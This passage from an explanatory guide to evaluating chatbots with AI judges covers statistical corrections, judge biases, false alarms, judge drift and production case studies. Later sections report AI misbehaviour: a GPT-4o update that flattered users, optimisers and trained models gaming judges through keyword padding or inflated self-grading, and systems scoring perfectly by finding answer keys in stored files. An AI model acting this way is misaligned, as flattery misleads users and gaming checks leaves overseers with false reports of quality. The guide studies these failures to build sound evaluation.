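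Error rates measured on other datasets can also make an estimate for a single dataset inaccurate. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used AI judges to estimate what share of the images in part of an image-recognition test had wrong labels. Correcting the judges' results with error rates from four other sets of images gave estimates from 42% to 87%. The estimate was 48% when the error rates were measured against human labels for the test itself.

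### Corrections for rankings

In *PRECISE*, Divekar and Majumder (2026) used PPI to choose between versions of a search engine in an Amazon shopping app in India. Many customers mixed Hindi and English in their searches, and the team had two prompts for rewriting these searches into clearer English. People labelled the results of 100 searches in about two hours, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged 8,400 more. The team measured the share of the top four results that were relevant.

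| Improvement over the existing search | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | +2.5 points | +2.7 points |
| Human labels alone | +4.6 points | +2.5 points |
| PPI | +5.0 points | +4.1 points |
| Daily sales in a live test | +4.1% | +1.7% |

The live test supported the corrected ranking over the judge's, but the human labels alone had already produced the same order. The corrected figures also put the second prompt slightly ahead when only the top result was measured. The case shows that a company can use PPI under a deadline, but it is weak evidence that PPI improved the decision.

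*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports that, in a controlled test with 30 labels, the method reduced the standard error from 4.45 points to 3.50, about as much as adding 18 labels would. However, another table in the *PRECISE* paper gives the method's standard error as 4.45 for what seems to be the same set-up, which would mean no gain. Divekar also found little benefit from having more than 100 judged searches per labelled one. In theory, the benefit should level off even earlier, since with tuned PPI ten verdicts per label already give about 91% of the largest possible gain.

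Correcting a ranking of individual answers is harder because each answer has its own quality and style. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* with sets of 30 answers built from true and false statements. About half contained extra clauses that sounded authoritative but added nothing. Fifteen judges compared the answers in pairs, and the aim was to find the five answers with no false statements.

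By counting wins, Llama 3.1 8B identified only 50% of the best five. With a style correction like the leaderboard one described earlier, it identified 82%. Four other cheap judges improved by 20 points or more, but the correction made no difference to the strongest models.

But the problem of telling quality from style remains. Xu and colleagues proved that when each answer has its own quality and a fixed style, the comparisons contain no information about how much to correct for style, however many the team collects. The correction worked because the researchers had made elaboration unrelated to quality. On two public datasets where longer answers tended to be better, the correction made the rankings worse.

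A few human labels can be enough to decide whether to apply the correction. The researchers applied it only if it brought the scores closer to the known quality of at least ten answers. This rule never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but the trials reused so few sets of answers that the true rate of harmful corrections could be as high as 6%. The alternative is the test described earlier, which uses plain and elaborate versions of the same content.

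### How the labelled answers must be chosen

All these corrections depend on how the shop chose the labelled answers. In the earlier example of an uneven sample, the shop chose the 400 reviewed answers so that the judge had passed half of them, while the specialist passed about 52%. Plain PPI would therefore raise the judge's overall pass rate from 82% to 84%, as if the judge were slightly too strict. Weighting each reviewed answer by the number of answers it represents gives the right result, about 73%.

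### When the chatbot or the judge changes

If the shop replaces its judge, it can run the new judge on the same 400 answers and use the existing labels to calculate a new correction. If the chatbot or the customers' questions change, the old labels may no longer apply.

Suppose the share of good answers falls from 74% to 60% after an update, while the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge's pass rate falls to about 78%. PPI with the old audit subtracts ten points and gives 68%, which understates the decline by more than half. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 60%. Its advantage is that it can track a change in quality without new labels, as long as the judge's error rates hold steady.

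The judge's error rates may change if the update also makes the chatbot more polished. Suppose the judge now catches only 30% of bad answers instead of 50%. Its pass rate rises to about 86%, which PPI corrects to 76% and Rogan-Gladen to 77%. Both corrected figures are higher than the original 74%, although quality has fallen by 14 points. The shop can detect this drop only by collecting human labels on the new answers.

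### Bias in the human labels

Both corrections treat the specialist's verdicts as the truth, so any bias in those verdicts carries over into the result. Suppose a hurried specialist passed 20 bad answers because they read well, and the judge passed them too. The true pass rate in the audit is then 69%, not 74%, and the judge's average error is 15 points, not 10. The corrected pass rate should therefore be 67%, but PPI still gives 72%.

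When the judge and the specialist share a fluency bias, the corrected figure is wrong but appears more precise. Its margin of error is 3.9 points with the biased labels, whereas it would be 4.3 with accurate ones, because the shared mistakes make the judge and the specialist seem to agree more closely.

Dorner and colleagues point out that their results apply equally to crowdworkers. If crowdworkers' labels don't reliably match the standard a company cares about, they need the same kind of correction, using a smaller set of expert labels.

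*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction that doesn't require perfect labels. It combines several imperfect measurements, such as labels from different models, and estimates each one's error rates from how they agree and disagree. In simulations, its estimates had little bias. The method assumes that the measurements' errors are independent once it has accounted for features of the text, such as how hard an item is to label. As with a panel of judges, a fluency bias that all the judges share would remain, unless those features capture fluency.

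The shop can estimate the specialist's own error by having a second specialist regrade a random 100 of the 400 answers, slowly and without seeing the first verdicts. If the second specialist passes 69% of those answers and the first, working faster, passed 74%, the shop should lower its corrected figure by about five points and widen the margin of error to account for the small sample.

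## Combining the methods in a working product

Each method leaves some bad answers uncaught, so the shop needs several of them. It can run the cheapest and most certain checks first:

1. A script checks every answer for facts that code can settle, such as refund deadlines and prices.
2. A judge compares the remaining claims with the current policy, or with a reference answer or rubric if the question has one.
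3. Separate judge prompts grade what no source can settle, such as whether the answer is easy to follow.
4. Before a new version of the chatbot goes live, a judge compares its answers with the old version's, in both orders.
5. Support specialists grade a random sample of all answers, including those that passed every check, without seeing the earlier verdicts.

The polished answer about the headphones fails at the first step, and a high clarity score at the third step must not change that result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) applies the same principle to software that revises prompts automatically, where a rejection by a fixed rule always overrides a language model's approval.

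The factual checks should also apply to the comparison at the fourth step. If one of the two answers fails them, it loses, whichever answer the judge prefers. The judge then decides only when both answers pass, and a preference for polish does less harm in those cases.

Sending a failed answer to a person is safer than letting the judge's complaints trigger an automatic rewrite. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) warns that automatic revision can do worse than taking no action when many of the complaints are wrong.

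Evaluating 10,000 answers takes 30,000 calls if each answer gets one call for the source check and two for separate criteria. At the prices Soumik reported, those calls cost $30 to $450. If a specialist needs three minutes per answer, auditing 400 answers takes 20 hours, so human time will probably cost more than the judges.

The next table compares the methods on six common failures. The polished and plain pairs and the fixed labelled set test the judge, while the other methods test the chatbot's answers.

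| Method | Fluent factual error | Omission | Padding | Confident tone | Order effects | Judge drift | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Yes, if code can calculate the fact | Fixed items only | Word limits only | No | None arise | None arises | No calls |
| Reference answer or question-specific rubric | Yes, on the points covered | Yes, if listed | Only with a deduction | Reduces its effect | None arise | No | One call per answer or criterion; up to an hour of expert time per question |
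| Claims checked against sources | Yes, if the source is right | No | No | Reduces its effect | None arise | No | One call per answer or per claim |
| Judge with separate criteria | Only if it knows the fact | Partly | Partly | No | None arise | No | One call per criterion |
| Comparison in both orders | Only if it knows the fact | Partly | May reward it | May reward it | Yes | No | Two calls per pair |
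| Panel of three judges | Not if it misleads most of them | Partly | Partly | Not if they share the bias | Only with a swap | Partly | Three times the calls |
| Polished and plain pairs | No | No | Measures the bias | Measures the bias | Only with a swap | Yes, if repeated | Two calls per pair, plus a human check of the content |
| Fixed labelled set | No | No | No | No | None arise | Yes | About 400 labels once, then 400 calls per run |
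| Random human audit | Yes, if reviewers have the policy | Yes | Partly | Partly | None arise | Yes, but slowly | 300 to 400 labels per audit |

No grading method fully removes the bias toward a confident tone. The shop has to measure that bias separately, and its reviewers may share it.

### MagicSchool and the flood of false alarms

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools, and millions of teachers use them. Its evaluation system runs after the AI has answered, so it doesn't block any answers. Each of 21 evaluators checks for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or excessive praise, and returns a pass or fail with a reason. Analysts review the failures to decide whether the product needs to change.

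*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed those analysts. Over six months, the system made 2.5 million evaluations and reported about 140,000 failures. A second model re-examined every reported failure and didn't confirm 94% of them. The second model could also have been wrong, so the true rate of false alarms may differ from 94%, but few of the flags were reproducible.

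False alarms outnumber real ones when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are bad and a judge wrongly fails 1% of the good ones. Analysts will receive about 100 false alarms and at most 10 real ones.

The team made three changes:

- **Repeated runs.** For 16 of the evaluators, the same judge grades an answer up to three, four or five times, and the answer fails only if every run fails it. The first pass ends the process, so most answers need only about one call. The system records split verdicts but keeps them out of the main queue.
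- **New judge choices.** The team chose among Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for each evaluator separately.
- **Softer rubrics.** Depending on the evaluator, a failure now has to be unambiguous, or dominate the response, or show in the response as a whole instead of in one item on a checklist. The old rubric for excessive praise could fail a response for three phrases of praise. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must also crowd out the teaching.

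The team measured the effect on 2,482 synthetic test cases built from requests likely to cause trouble. It also wrote 570 examples of severe failures that the evaluators should always catch, 12 to 79 for each evaluator.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (share of flags that were real) | 0.6% | 48.9% |
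| Severe failures caught, by evaluator | 73% to 100% | 100% for all 21 |

This is a large practical gain because an analyst who reads 88 flags will find more real failures than one who reads 4,002. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the three changes. In an early test on three evaluators with unchanged rubrics, moving from one run to three cut flags by about 40%, but Rohlfs and colleagues believe the rubric changes mattered most.

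However, the study is about false alarms, which are the opposite error to passing a fluent mistake. A judge that passed every answer would raise no false alarms. Which error deserves more attention depends on the product. MagicSchool's real failures are rare, while the shop's chatbot answers badly about a quarter of the time and its judge misses half of the bad answers.

The rate of missed failures is also unknown, because people checked the answers that the evaluators flagged, but the team had no human labels for the answers that the evaluators passed. The severe cases were synthetic and deliberately obvious, and catching all 12 in the smallest group is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. The team tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases it used to report the results. The rise from 24 real failures to 43 is uncertain too, because fixed rules helped to sort the earlier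 flags, while people checked all the later ones. Thirty of the 43 were malformed or cut-off responses, which have little to do with persuasive prose.

Each change could let more moderate errors through. If a judge fails a certain kind of bad answer 80% of the time, three independent runs will all fail it only 51% of the time (0.8³). Repeated runs usually agree more often than independent runs would, so the real loss should be smaller. The rule that a failure must dominate the response is riskier for the shop. Only one of the five claims in the headphones answer is wrong, so a judge following that rule could pass it. MagicSchool didn't apply this rule to its factual accuracy evaluator, and the shop shouldn't either.

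### Changing the judge

A vendor's upgrade to a judge model caused MagicSchool's pass rate for factual accuracy to fall from 97% to 11% in a single day, and the team had to spend time confirming that the AI's answers hadn't become worse. A smaller drop, say from 97% to 93%, could easily have been mistaken for a real decline in quality.

The shop can prevent this by keeping the judge model at one exact version. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends this, along with a full revalidation before each update and an alert if results on a fixed set of cases move by more than 5% from their baseline. When the shop switches versions, it should regrade some old answers with the new judge so it can compare this month's scores with last month's.

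Newer judges aren't necessarily better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax M2 model on three sets of answer pairs in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. None of the nine comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement in accuracy. The latest release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the order of the answers was reversed.

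The software around the judge can change scores too. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't record how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of a large gain in accuracy was real. The shop should store the judge's raw replies, along with the prompt and model version that produced them.

*PromptOps* points out that an unchanged judge can agree less with people when customers' behaviour or the company's policies change. The random human audit therefore has to continue even if nobody changes the judge.

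Changes to the chatbot's own prompt need the same caution. In a test reported in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, adding generic rules to the prompt of a small Qwen model cut the number of document-based answers that met the requirements from 26 to 9 out of 30.

### Agreement figures from other products

Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, uses judges to test its support chatbots. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes checks on a chatbot that helps customers find a missing card. Three analysts labelled each example, and the team used the majority label. Software then rewrote the judge's prompt using some of the labels, and the team measured the judge's accuracy on held-back examples.

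| Check | Always choosing the commoner label | First prompt | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Verifying the customer's input | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Checking the delivery data | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

Tuning improved the judge on every check, but it still got about a quarter of the delivery-data cases wrong. The 88.9% is also less reliable than it looks, because that check had only 90 examples. Thirty percent of them is 27, so the tuned judge beat the trivial rule by about three examples.

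With the tuned prompt, models also agreed with each other more. On card reissues, GPT-5 and o3 reached a kappa of 0.95 with each other, while GPT-4.1 mini's 82% accuracy on the same check implies a kappa of only about 0.64 with the analysts. A clear prompt can make models agree closely on a verdict that experts would reject.

Among the versions Nubank released, those with fewer failures in the judges' tests also had higher customer satisfaction. This is useful evidence that the tests predict what customers like, but later versions also gained new abilities, such as reissuing cards, which could have improved both measures. Satisfied customers also may not know that an answer was wrong.

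Shopify tests Sidekick, its assistant for merchants, on samples of real conversations labelled by at least three product experts. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* reports that repeated prompt changes raised the kappa between the LLM judges and people from 0.02 to 0.61, compared with 0.69 between people. The post doesn't state whether the 0.61 was measured on conversations kept out of the tuning.

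Revising the prompt doesn't always fix a weak judge. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) examines a GPT-4o mini judge that checks database queries for a telecom company. The judge's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.42 on a random sample but only 0.04 on a harder set drawn mainly from queries it had flagged. On the harder set, it wrongly rejected 77% of the good queries and missed 14% of the bad ones. Four revised prompts cut wrongful rejections to between 4% and 11% but raised the share of bad queries missed to between 58% and 74%. Replacing the judge with Qwen3.6-27B raised kappa to 0.72 on the harder set and 0.94 on the random sample.

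Even a small audit can expose a badly written rubric. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a support assistant at a government agency whose judge reported a hallucination rate of 60%. A person checked 20 of the verdicts and found that the rubric had the judge compare the assistant's answers with what human operators had done, so the judge penalised the assistant for proposing fixes it had no power to carry out.

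### Good metrics and doubtful testers

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI completed the release of an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. No test before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

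User approval hid the problem and may also have contributed to it. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Sycophancy differs from fluency bias, but both can raise people's approval of an answer without making it better, and when they do, a user test repeats the judge's mistake instead of correcting it.

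The case doesn't prove that a tester's doubt should always stop a release, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. OpenAI responded by letting concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, and by adding tests for sycophancy. The shop could follow a simpler version. If a specialist thinks the new chatbot sounds too sure of itself, the team delays the release, collects 50 answers to questions where the policy is unclear, and counts how many state a guess as fact.

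### Tuning repeatedly against one judge

Suppose the shop tries 20 prompts for its chatbot and keeps the one the judge scores highest. If all 20 are equally good, and the random error in each measured pass rate has a standard deviation of three points, the winner will appear about 5.6 points better than it is. A test on new questions would reveal this.

Testing on new questions won't reveal a judge's consistent preference for polish, because the judge will overrate the polished prompt on those too. Each round of tuning can push the chatbot further toward polish.

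Wahi saw this happen in software for reviewing contracts. An automatic optimiser exploited the judge's bias toward certain keywords by making the system begin every explanation with a block of standard phrases containing them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding defects didn't change.

Training a model against a judge can have a stronger effect. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen3 model answer school math problems, grade its own answers without reference answers, and train on the ones it preferred. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, this inflation disappeared.

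Other judges also accepted wrong answers more often after training. A panel of three models from different companies, which accepted an answer only if all three did, passed 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. The wrong answers that the original judge accepted became shorter on average, so padding doesn't explain the result.

Zhou had deliberately limited the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. With normal reasoning on a related set of problems, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate was only about 9 points. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, because a pass rate can't go above 100%. The shop's chatbot is right 74% of the time, so its gap could be at most 26 points.

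Requiring the judge to commit to its own solution before using the model's answer cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. This works for arithmetic that the judge can do, but a judge that hasn't been given the refund policy can't reliably work out its own answer to a refund question.

Detailed rubrics don't prevent the problem either. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o mini grading each criterion. Three stronger models then checked the criteria that GPT-4o mini had marked as newly satisfied. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% at the end. With a stronger grader in training, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

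A stronger grader couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

Gains from tuning with one judge sometimes hold up under others. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), prompts that a Llama judge helped select still beat a rival method's prompts when judges from other model families regraded the outputs against reference answers. The whole gain is therefore unlikely to come from one judge's preferences, though the judges may share some of them.

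### Safeguards against overfitting

The most important safeguard is a set of human labels that nobody uses for tuning. Wahi reports a judge that matched the reference scores 80% of the time on the 15 software projects used to tune it, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. Most of the reference scores in the full set came from another model rather than people, but the 28-point drop is still a clear warning against relying on results from the tuning data.

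The held-out set has to be large enough to give a useful estimate. If the shop reserves 160 of its 400 labelled answers, about 42 of them will be bad, and the margin of error on the judge's specificity will be about 15 percentage points. Engineers should see only the overall result, because reading the individual errors and fixing them would turn the set into tuning data. After tuning the chatbot, the shop also needs fresh labels on the new answers.

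A second judge can give an earlier warning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading a model's responses every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. This check won't work if both judges favour polished answers, because both scores will rise.

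Wahi uses planted test cases that a system can pass only by cheating, which can reveal problems that scores alone don't show. The first such case was an accident, because its answer key treated an ordinary full stop in a contract as a serious violation. Some systems still scored 47 out of 47 because they had found the answer key in stored files. Without access to those files, one of them scored 68.1%.

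To measure fluency bias, the team should plant polished answers with known errors among those its judge grades and track how many the judge rejects. It should replace some of the planted answers regularly, since engineers who keep seeing the same cases will start to tune for them.

### A tool for testing judges

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a free, open-source tool from the research organisation RAND that can generate many of these tests. A team supplies some graded answers and its judge's configuration, and a language model writes altered versions of the answers. Some changes should reverse the verdict, such as rewriting a good answer so that it breaks the rubric. Others shouldn't affect it, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing, or making the answer longer or shorter without changing its content. The tool also repeats identical requests to check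 whether the verdict is stable. People can accept, edit or reject each altered answer before the judge grades it.

Dev and colleagues tried the tool with four judges on each of four sets of tasks, and no judge was reliable on all of them. Layout changes produced the judges' lowest average scores on two of the three sets where the tool tested both layout changes and paraphrasing. In one test, the tool planted violations in records of AI agents at work. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 11 of the 16 records correctly, while the other three judges each got 14 right. These results are demonstrations more than measurements, since most tests used only ten examples and a gap of three records could be chance.

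The tool scores a judge by whether it gives the expected grade to the altered answer. A judge that gives the same wrong grade to the original and the paraphrase would therefore look unstable. The shop should also have the judge grade the originals and count how many verdicts change. The shop would need to add its own test for confident tone, because the standard alterations don't cover it.

The generated tests need checking too. People had to edit 14 of the 16 agent records with planted violations, partly because the model that wrote them tended not to produce harmful behaviour.
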